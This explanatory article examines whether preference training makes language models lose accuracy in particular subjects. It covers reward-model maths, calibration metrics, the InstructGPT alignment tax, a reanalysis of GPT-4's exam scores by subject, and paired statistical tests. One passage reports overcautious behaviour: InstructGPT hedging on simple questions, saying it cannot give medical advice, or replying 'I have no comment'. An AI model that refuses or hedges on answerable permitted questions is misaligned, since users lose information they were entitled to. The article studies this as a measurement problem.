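# Uneven Loss of Subject Knowledge After Preference Training: Measurement, Causes and Detection

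## What preference training changes, and what it means to lose knowledge

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Preference training is one of the stages that turn such a model into an assistant, and most leading assistants have gone through some form of it. Developers collect judgments from paid raters or other models about which of two or more answers is better, then adjust the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely.

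Preference training can make a model worse in some subjects without lowering its average score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions in four subjects, and preference training raises a model's score by four points in history and three in computing, but lowers it by five in medicine and two in law. The average stays the same, so a team that checks only the average will release the model without knowing that it got worse at medicine. To judge whether this has happened to a real model, we need to know how the training changes the probability of an answer and what counts as losing knowledge, which is not obvious.

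### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, with the objective of making the actual text as probable as possible. The model picks up most of what it knows about pharmacology or contract law at this stage, because knowing some pharmacology makes the next word of a pharmacology textbook easier to predict. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to help anybody. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the training goal is to capture the statistics of language and the user's goal is something else.

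An example in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a model can contain a fact before anyone trains it to be helpful. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

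In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. The prediction objective is the same as before, but the set of texts is much smaller and tidier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI made from its GPT-3 model. Tülu 3 used about a million.

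Preference training follows, and many recent training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions, and training reinforces the attempts that pass, rather than those that raters prefer.

Real training recipes are now more complicated than this four-step list. Some developers train ten or more specialist models and then distil them into one; Lambert cites NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 as examples. So a gap between a base model and the released assistant does not by itself show that preference training caused it. The fair comparison is between the model just before the preference stage and the model just after it.

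Supervised fine-tuning is a serious alternative explanation for lost knowledge. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) that Lambert recounts, a model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and then had to navigate using left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%, so the model lost an ability it already had. Later work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) traces the difference to where the training text comes from. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, so the model tends to stay close to its starting point, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on outside text that may be very different from what it would write. Street navigation is very different from medicine, but these results are a reason not to assume that the preference stage did the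 damage.

### What the preference objective rewards

The classic version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

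The link between the numbers and the rankings is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the reward only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

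The language model then trains to earn high reward without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

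This problem has an exact solution. Dividing through by $-\beta$ turns it into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Apart from a term that does not depend on $\pi$, that average is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and a copy of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with every probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. A KL divergence cannot go below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. So the best possible model is

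$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ just rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In words: new probability is proportional to old probability times exp(reward / beta). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, aims at the same target without a separate reward model, by solving this equation for the reward, putting the result into Bradley-Terry, where $Z$ cancels, and training the language model directly on the preference pairs.

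Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the right answer's reward is one point higher, its odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises to 92%. If the wrong answer's reward is one point higher instead, perhaps because it reads better, the right answer's probability falls to 17%. With $\beta$ at 2, it would fall only to 48%.

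If the two answers have equal rewards, their odds do not change. In theory, then, preference training should not affect a subject in which the reward model gives all answers equal rewards. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, and it changes weights that every subject shares, so training for friendlier cooking advice can shift an answer about drug doses that nobody sampled or scored. The penalty may not prevent this, because it measures drift only on the prompts in $D$.

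### Accuracy, calibration and ECE

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration is how well its confidence matches that share. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual definition for classifiers, under which a model is perfectly calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. A perfectly calibrated model can still be of little use, for example if it gives every answer 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time.

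Expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard summary measure of calibration. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) groups answers into bins by confidence and defines ECE as the average gap between each bin's mean accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the bin's share of the answers.

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

In an example with ten answers, five have 90% confidence. Three of those are right, so accuracy in that bin is 60% and the gap is 0.3. The other five have 60% confidence and four are right, so accuracy is 80% and the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

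The model was overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, but ECE adds up both errors without recording their direction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy. For the ten answers, that is 75% minus 70%, or only 0.05. A comparison of subjects should use both figures and far more than ten answers, since one more lucky guess in the 90% bin would have cut the ECE from 0.25 to 0.15. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists alternatives, including the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome), but says ECE is still the most common measure.

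Testers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. On multiple-choice questions, they usually take the probability the model assigns to its chosen option. They can also ask the model to state a percentage in words. For free-form answers, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a method that samples many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the chosen answer's group as the confidence. These methods can give different values for the same model, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same method both times.

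There is a theoretical reason to watch calibration closely at the preference stage. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), models that learn by predicting text, as in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, should often end up calibrated over the meanings of their answers. The theory neither predicts this nor rules it out for RLHF, DPO or verifiable rewards. The formula for the optimum shows how calibration could get worse. Suppose that, on many questions, the model's leading answer has 60% probability and is right 60% of the time. If the reward model gives that answer a one-point bonus whether or not it is right, its probability rises to 92% while accuracy stays at 60%. Published measurements point this way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several works in which calibration got much worse after training, including the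 OpenAI report with GPT-4's calibration plot.

### Four things that look like lost knowledge

Before preference training, a model correctly tells a tester that vitamin K reverses the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. After training, it no longer answers the same question properly, and at least four different things could be wrong.

The fact may be gone from the weights, which is lost knowledge in the strict sense. The model now answers "vitamin C", and it still gets the question wrong when the question is reworded, when the right answer is offered in a list of options, and after a little further training on *other* pharmacology questions. (Training on the warfarin question itself would prove nothing, because it would teach the fact again.) This kind of loss is very hard to establish, because every failed attempt to get the fact out could also mean that the tester has not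 found the right prompt.

The fact may instead still be in the weights, but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. The model answers the plain question with "vitamin C", but answers "vitamin K" again if the tester puts five solved pharmacology questions first. A user who types only the plain question still gets the wrong answer, just as if the fact had been erased. Getting a model to show what it knows, through the prompt, the format or light training, is called elicitation. Lambert holds that lighter forms of post-training mostly work by eliciting abilities the base model already has, but thinks the idea fits today's compute-heavy recipes less well. If that is right, some losses are probably failures of elicitation. The small scale of post-training also points that way, at least for older models. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used under 2% of the computation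 that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. This is suggestive at best, since a small amount of computation can still move weights in a harmful direction.

The model may also be able to recall the fact easily but answer in a form that gets no credit. It might say that it cannot give medical advice and suggest a pharmacist, or that several vitamins interact with warfarin and the answer depends on the patient. It might also write a helpful paragraph about vitamin K when the grading script accepts only the letter B. Ouyang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in InstructGPT. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with and without an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. For the largest model trained with plain RLHF, the instruction raised the share of true answers from 75.5% to 94.4% but lowered the share of answers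 both true and informative from 75.2% to 58.8%. The weights were the same in both runs. The researchers also noticed that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions even without such an instruction, and suspected that this was partly because they had told their raters to reward humility.

Finally, the model may give the right answer with the wrong confidence. For example, it may correctly answer "vitamin K" with 99% confidence when only 70% of all the pharmacology answers it gives with that confidence are correct. This can happen even if accuracy has not dropped at all. Detecting the fault requires a group of answers, because a single answer cannot show whether 99% was too high.

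An accuracy score gives the same zero whether a model has lost a fact, retains it but fails to produce it, or refuses to answer, and it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence is well calibrated. These failures need very different repairs. A refusal may need only a change to the preference data or the grader, whereas a lost fact has to be taught again.

Testing base models requires the same care. Ouyang and colleagues show an exchange in which GPT-3, asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, replies that pumpkins are strong magnets. They note that the prompt had not set GPT-3 up to answer questions. A tester who compares a badly prompted base model with a preference-trained assistant will underestimate how much knowledge the base model had to lose.

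### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The worry about preference training goes back to InstructGPT. When OpenAI tested the new models on public language tasks in 2022, several scores were lower than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning the ability a model loses on standard tasks when it is trained to behave as wanted. These are their results for the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt. The last column shows a version in which OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RLHF, which recovered most of the loss.

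| Task (score) | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likely next event (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a conclusion follows (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

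Scores fell sharply in reading comprehension and translation but rose on RTE. Which training stage caused a fall depends on the task and even on the prompt. When the prompt includes solved examples, the DROP score holds steady through supervised fine-tuning and falls under RLHF. Without examples, GPT-3 scores 27.5 on DROP, the fine-tuned model 15.8 and the RLHF model 13.1, so most of the fall happens before preference training. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the fine-tuned model in the table is not quite the one that RLHF started from. OpenAI trained the starting model with fewer passes over the data and added some pretraining text.

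OpenAI tried a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value with GPT-3 itself as the reference, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty held the model close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts, which were not much like reading-comprehension tests.

It is also unclear how much of the tax was lost knowledge. SQuADv2 and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, so they test reading more than recall. Their F1 score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, and OpenAI cut off each reply at the first line break, so a model that had learned to answer in full sentences would lose points even if it understood the passage. Answer style less easily explains the drop of about three points on HellaSwag, because the model writes nothing in that test and the tester compares the probabilities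 of given endings.

These results come from a 2020 base model, one team of contractors and a training recipe far simpler than those of 2026, so the size of the performance loss in 2022 is no guide to its size today. The table also reports results by task rather than by subject, so it would not show a drop in medicine that was offset by a gain in history.

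## Comparing accuracy before and after training, subject by subject

To find out whether preference training made a model less accurate in some subject, a tester gives the model the same questions before and after training and compares its accuracy in each subject. Calculating the differences is easy, but it is harder to choose the two versions, prompt them fairly, and distinguish real changes from the variation between repeated runs of the same test.

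### Checkpoints and prompts

The tester first picks two checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), ideally from just before and just after preference training. Outsiders often have only the base model and the finished assistant, and comparing those can be misleading. If a model's accuracy in medicine fell five points during supervised fine-tuning and then rose two during preference training, the tester would see a three-point drop and might wrongly blame preference training for it.

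Everything else should stay the same, including the hardware. When Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026) moved an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B model to a different type of graphics card, its score on one reasoning test rose by half a point.

Giving both versions the same prompt can be unfair to the base model, as GPT-3's reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin showed. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with the checkpoints they came from, on 12 public tests. They gave the base models solved examples before the questions, to teach the answer format, and gave the assistants only the questions. When they left the examples out, base models with extra training on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they put their answers inside code,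 where the grader could not find them. Some other models, trained to reason about code, gave a number when the options were numbers, although the prompt asked for a letter.

Solved examples also change the default behaviour that tests of truthfulness and safety measure, so Harmon and colleagues dropped those tests from their comparisons with base models. The problem is milder when comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training, because supervised fine-tuning has usually taught both to follow instructions. Even so, a tester should read a few dozen of the apparent losses before counting any.

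### Lost and gained items

The tester records whether each checkpoint answered each question correctly. A question the model got right before training and wrong afterward is a lost item, and the reverse is a gained item.

Suppose a model's accuracy on 100 medical questions falls from 80% to 70%. It may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, lost 13 and gained three, or lost 25 and gained 15. The average falls equally in all three cases, but in the last a quarter of the test went from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues count losses and gains separately because facts are not interchangeable. A model that forgets one US president does not make up for it by learning another. When Alibaba's developers turned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into a coding model by further pretraining, it lost 7.6% of items and gained 6.2%, after a correction for guessing, so the average would have changed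 by only a point or two.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The model never knew some of the items counted as lost. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question will guess right a quarter of the time, and if it guesses right before training and wrong after, the tester records a loss.

Harmon and colleagues use accuracy scores alone to estimate how often a model guesses correctly. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. There are then $k-1$ wrong guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy $a$ has made lucky guesses on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. At 80% accuracy with four options, that share is 6.7%, and the model knows only 73.3% of the answers. At 40% accuracy, it knows 20%, so a model has little knowledge to lose in a weak subject.

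A chance loss requires a lucky guess before training and an error after it. The expected share of chance losses is therefore

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\times\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, the correction for lost items is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, or two points, so a raw loss of 10% becomes 8%. The paper's illustration gives "about 6%" for this case, which does not follow from its formula. The correction for gained items is the same. If 13% of items are lost and 3% gained, the corrected figures are 11% and 1%, and the net fall is still ten points.

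The correction is probably too small. It multiplies by the model's overall error rate, but the model is wrong more often on questions where it has to guess. For example, an unchanged model with 80% accuracy that guesses afresh on each run doesn't know 26.7% of the answers. On those questions, it has a 1/4 chance of being right in the first run and a 3/4 chance of being wrong in the second, so it will appear to lose 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of all items. The formula subtracts only 1.3%. However, a real model that doesn't know an answer may choose the same wrong option every time. It would then lose no items by chance, and the formula would subtract too much. We can't tell from the accuracy scores which of these is happening.

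### Running the unchanged model twice

It is better to measure chance losses directly, by testing the model twice before preference training and counting the questions it gets right the first time and wrong the second. These losses occur because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, it will be right on the first run and wrong on the second with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 9% for a question it gets right nine times in ten and 25% for one it gets right half the time.

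Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many items they appear to lose. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.8 will, on average, lose 16% of items between two identical runs and gain another 16%. A model that always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and fails the rest will lose none.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a small retest of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 should have rejected all 18 flawed items, but it rejected nine on the first run and eight on the second. Although the totals differed by only one, the verdict changed on seven items with no training between the runs. The model rejected four of these only on the first run and three only on the second.

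Turning off random sampling reduces the variation between runs but does not eliminate it. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions, repeated the same command, and found that 1.3% of the results had flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With different serving software or hardware, up to 2.8% flipped. These flips come from rounding. Computers add long lists of low-precision numbers in varying order, which can slightly change the total, and a tiny difference can change a word early in an answer and then everything after it. When the researchers added a little randomness by setting the temperature to 0.3, about 20% of results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test, flipped on each run.

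Losses after preference training are meaningful only when compared with this background rate, which a tester should measure separately for each subject. If 13% of medicine items are lost after training and 11% are lost between two runs of the old model, only 2 percentage points are left to explain.

A more thorough approach is to ask each checkpoint every question several times, say ten, and compare how often it is right. A drop from nine right answers to two is a real loss, but a drop from six to five probably isn't. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how much this can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, the gap must reach about 11 points to be significant if the tester treats the two scores as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question lowers that threshold to 8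 points, and averaging repeated answers as well brings it down to between 2 and 4.

Wang uses the term "data noise" for the error that comes from testing a model on only a sample of the possible questions. Another equally good sample of medical questions, for example, would have given a somewhat different result. Testers can reduce this error only by adding questions, not by collecting repeated answers to the same ones.

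### GPT-4 on 28 exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's accuracy by subject before and after RLHF, using the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

Scores on the individual exams changed much more. Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The average could be hiding real damage, or these changes could be noise. The report also gives the number of questions in each exam, so we can check which.

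For microeconomics there were only 30 questions, and the scores correspond to 27 right answers before and 23 after. If the two scores were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.900 \times 0.100}{30} + \frac{0.767 \times 0.233}{30}} = 0.095,$$

or 9.5 points. The fall of 13.3 points is 1.4 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time. The chemistry exam had 60 questions, and its rise from 35 to 43 right answers is about 1.5 standard errors.

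The table below gives the same calculation for every exam. The last column, $z$, is the change divided by its standard error, and the rows are sorted by $z$, from the largest fall to the largest rise. AP exams are American school exams that can earn university credit.

| Exam | Questions | Base (%) | After RLHF (%) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 | −1.72 |
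| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 | −1.41 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9 | 84.1 | −0.97 |
| SAT Maths | 58 | 91.4 | 86.2 | −0.89 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 | −0.87 |
| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5 | 66.2 | −0.86 |
| AP Psychology | 100 | 98.0 | 96.0 | −0.83 |
| AP Environmental Science | 80 | 72.5 | 67.5 | −0.69 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3 | 76.7 | −0.65 |
| AP Biology | 60 | 98.3 | 96.7 | −0.59 |
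| AP English Language | 45 | 55.6 | 51.1 | −0.42 |
| SAT Reading | 52 | 92.3 | 90.4 | −0.35 |
| AMC 10 (maths contest) | 25 | 28.0 | 24.0 | −0.32 |
| AP US History | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | −0.30 |
| AP US Government | 55 | 85.5 | 83.6 | −0.26 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0 | 62.5 | +0.23 |
| GRE Verbal | 40 | 87.5 | 90.0 | +0.35 |
| AP English Literature | 55 | 63.6 | 69.1 | +0.61 |
| Introductory Sommelier | 296 | 90.5 | 92.2 | +0.73 |
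| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8 | 77.1 | +0.76 |
| LSAT (law school entry) | 100 | 67.0 | 72.0 | +0.77 |
| AP Physics 2 | 45 | 62.2 | 71.1 | +0.90 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 | +0.93 |
| AMC 12 (maths contest) | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +0.98 |
| AP World History | 55 | 94.5 | 98.2 | +1.02 |
| Certified Sommelier | 298 | 83.2 | 86.2 | +1.03 |
| US Chemistry Olympiad (local) | 60 | 51.7 | 63.3 | +1.30 |
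| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 | +1.55 |

No exam reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. With 28 exams, one or two should have passed it by luck.

A single test can also combine all 28 exams. If RLHF had changed nothing and the standard errors were right, each $z^2$ would average about 1, so the 28 values would sum to about 28. The actual sum is 21.7. Chance alone would give a larger sum roughly 80% of the time, so on this test the changes in accuracy across exams are no larger than chance would produce.

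This is less reassuring than it seems, because the standard errors are probably too large. They are calculated as if the two scores were independent, but both models answered the same questions. Wang finds that for many tests, comparing two models question by question gives a variance for their difference that is about half of what the formula for independent scores gives. If that held here, every $z^2$ would double and the sum would be about 43, which would be exceeded by chance only 3% of the time. That figure is rough, since Wang's finding comes from other pairs of models and the approximation is poor for exams with only one or two wrong answers. The conclusion about GPT-4 still depends on how much the two sets of answers overlap, which can't be determined from the totals.

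The comparison also has problems that statistics cannot fix. It compares a base model with a finished one, so it cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of any other training in between. OpenAI had each model write an explanation at a temperature of 0.3 before choosing a letter, which adds randomness to both models' scores. On nine of the 28 exams, including both chemistry exams, OpenAI's code read the finished model's letter differently than on the others. OpenAI discovered this mismatch afterwards and believed it had little effect. It also did not check the RLHF data for exam questions, though it thought an overlap was unlikely.

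The scores in the RLHF column match a run in which GPT-4 saw only the text of the exams. OpenAI also tested the model after RLHF with the exams' pictures included, and it answered 27 of the 30 microeconomics questions correctly (90.0%), the same as the base model. The graphs may have helped, so this run does not exactly repeat the text-only one. Three exams had no pictures in their multiple-choice parts, so they give a better idea of how much scores vary by chance. Between the two runs, the psychology and English language scores each changed by one question, and the English literature score changed by two.

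### The medical questions

The medical set deserves more attention than microeconomics, even though its fall is much smaller. It comes from a self-assessment programme for practising doctors and has 1,080 questions, almost a third of the table's total. GPT-4 answered about 841 correctly before RLHF and 807 after, a fall of 3.1 percentage points (standard error 1.8, 95% interval from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 0.4).

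The published average almost entirely hides this because it gives each exam equal weight. A net loss of 34 medical answers lowers it by 0.11 points, while three more correct answers on the 25-question AMC 12 raise it by 0.43. If each question counts equally, GPT-4's accuracy falls slightly, from 78.0% to 77.8%.

The model's accuracy in medicine may have fallen by enough to matter to a hospital, or it may not have changed. With a $z$ of −1.72, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, and a tester who picks the most extreme of 28 results should expect to find a gap of roughly this size.

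### What a paired test would add

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a sharper method in 1947, which Kübler and colleagues adapted to compare two versions of a language model. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the lost and gained items matter. If training had made no difference to accuracy, each item that flipped would be equally likely to have flipped either way, like a fair coin. With $b$ lost items and $c$ gained ones, McNemar's statistic is

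$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and for a small test one can simply calculate the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses.

In the earlier example, a model lost 13 of 100 medical questions and gained three. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of 13 or more losses among those 16 changes would be about 1%. Treating the scores of 80% and 70% as independent would have given 5%. The paired test is stronger because it ignores the 84 questions on which the two versions agreed, while the independent formula treats their spread in difficulty as noise.

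The gain from using a paired test can be larger when the two models are very similar and there are many questions. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of a Llama model's working memory to make it cheaper to run, and its accuracy over about 25,000 questions fell by 0.79 percentage points. That drop is about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, which is borderline, but more than four in the paired test.

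McNemar's test requires a record of which questions each version got right, and OpenAI published only the totals for GPT-4. The totals still limit how strong the evidence could be. In microeconomics the net loss was four questions, so the strongest possible evidence would be four questions lost and none gained. If each changed question were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the probability of four losses out of four would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. So even with the full record, this drop on a 30-question exam could not have been significant at the 5% level.

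For the medical set, the full record could have settled the matter. The net loss is fixed at 34, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers flipped:

| Share of medical answers that flipped | Lost items | Gained items | Chance of so large a gap if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 | 37 | about 0.2% |
| 20% | 125 | 91 | about 2.5% |
| 30% | 179 | 145 | about 7% |

The drop would be hard to dismiss at 10%, even as the most extreme of 28, but unremarkable at 30%. Nobody outside the company can tell which row is closest to the truth. Wang asks leaderboard operators to release results for each question, ideally with several answers from each model, so that others can make such checks. Harmon and colleagues have posted the data for their own comparisons online.

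### Many subjects at once

Testing a model on 50 subjects gives 50 chances of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine the results into one test, and the differences between them are crucial when losses are uneven.

The simplest approach is to pool the lost and gained items from all subjects and run McNemar's test once. This works well if a model has become slightly worse at everything. It fails if gains in history and computing offset losses in medicine and law, because the gains and losses cancel in the pooled counts just as they do in the average.

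The second test, called the max drop test, looks for the subject with the worst drop. The tester calculates $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ for each subject and keeps the largest value. A computer then randomly counts each flipped item as a gain or a loss, with equal probability, and finds the largest value again. It repeats this thousands of times. If the observed value is larger than all but a few percent of the simulated values, the worst drop is too large to attribute to searching many subjects. In the paper's simulations, this was the most sensitive method when only one task had got worse.

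The third, Fisher's method, adds the logarithms of the separate probabilities and falls between the other two. It is useful when accuracy has dropped a little in each of several subjects and no single drop stands out.

The results of the last two methods depend on how the tester divides the questions into subjects, so the tester has to settle the list of subjects before anyone sees the scores. For example, GPT-4's correct answers on its two chemistry exams rose from a combined 66 to 81 out of 120, which is just past the usual threshold for significance even with the independent formula. A tester could report this as modest evidence of a gain only if they had decided to treat chemistry as one subject before seeing that both scores had risen.

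## Which subjects lose accuracy in open models

Anyone can download both versions of an open model, ask them the same questions and record every answer, which outsiders could not do for GPT-4. Harmon and colleagues did this for almost 30 pairs of models. Their 12 tests contain nearly 100 smaller ones, on topics such as virology and US history, which they sorted into nine categories. The assistants lost far more accuracy in two of the categories than in the others. This result is weaker evidence than it looks for the kind of uneven loss that an average conceals, because of what those two categories contain and because most of the pairs differ by more than preference training.

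### Losses and gains by category

The most relevant comparisons, which Harmon and colleagues call instruction tuning, are between a base model and the general-purpose assistant that the same developer built from it, usually with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B as percentages of all questions in each category, corrected for lucky guesses. The correction cancels out in the "change" columns, so they show roughly the change in ordinary accuracy. Comparisons with base models do not include the ninth category, safety.

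| Category | Llama 8B: lost | Gained | Change | Qwen 32B: lost | Gained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | −21.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 | −12.2 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | −9.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 | −7.6 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | −1.5 | 8.6 | 8.3 | −0.3 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | +2.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 | −0.7 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | +4.3 | 3.7 | 7.5 | +3.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | +6.1 | 4.6 | 9.0 | +4.4 |
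| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | +9.2 | 4.4 | 9.5 | +5.1 |
| Maths | 7.3 | 19.3 | +12.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 | +11.4 |
| All | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 | 6.7 | 8.2 | +1.5 |

Both models improved slightly overall, although Llama's accuracy in Culture fell by about 21 points.

Part of the contrast comes from how much each model knew about each subject before tuning. Llama initially knew the answers to 79.1% of the Culture questions but only 45.5% of those in science and technology (again after the correction). It lost about a third of what it knew in Culture and about an eighth in science and technology. The gap is still large, but smaller than the drops of 25.3 and 5.9 percentage points suggest.

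Larger models lost less overall. Across the Qwen2.5 assistants, total losses fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 8.2% at 7 billion, 8.0% at 14 billion and 6.7% at 32 billion. Gains shrank too, from 10.5% for the smallest model to 8.2% for the largest. (One sentence of the paper has gains growing with size, but its tables and its own summary have them shrinking.)

The two worst categories, Culture and Knowledge, did not follow this trend. As the models grew, Culture losses were 11.7%, 16.5%, 14.0% and 15.2%, and Knowledge losses were 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3%. Similarly, in the assistants that Alibaba built from its coding models, total losses fell from 13.0% in the smallest to 8.4% in the largest, while Knowledge losses rose from 12.6% to 17.6%. So a developer can't assume that a bigger model will avoid large losses in particular categories.

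### What the two categories contain

The name "Culture" is misleading because the category has little to do with art, religion or the customs of any country. It consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. In one, the model judges whether a made-up sentence about an athlete is plausible. In the other, it picks the film most like those on a short list. Questions about world religions are in the liberal arts category.

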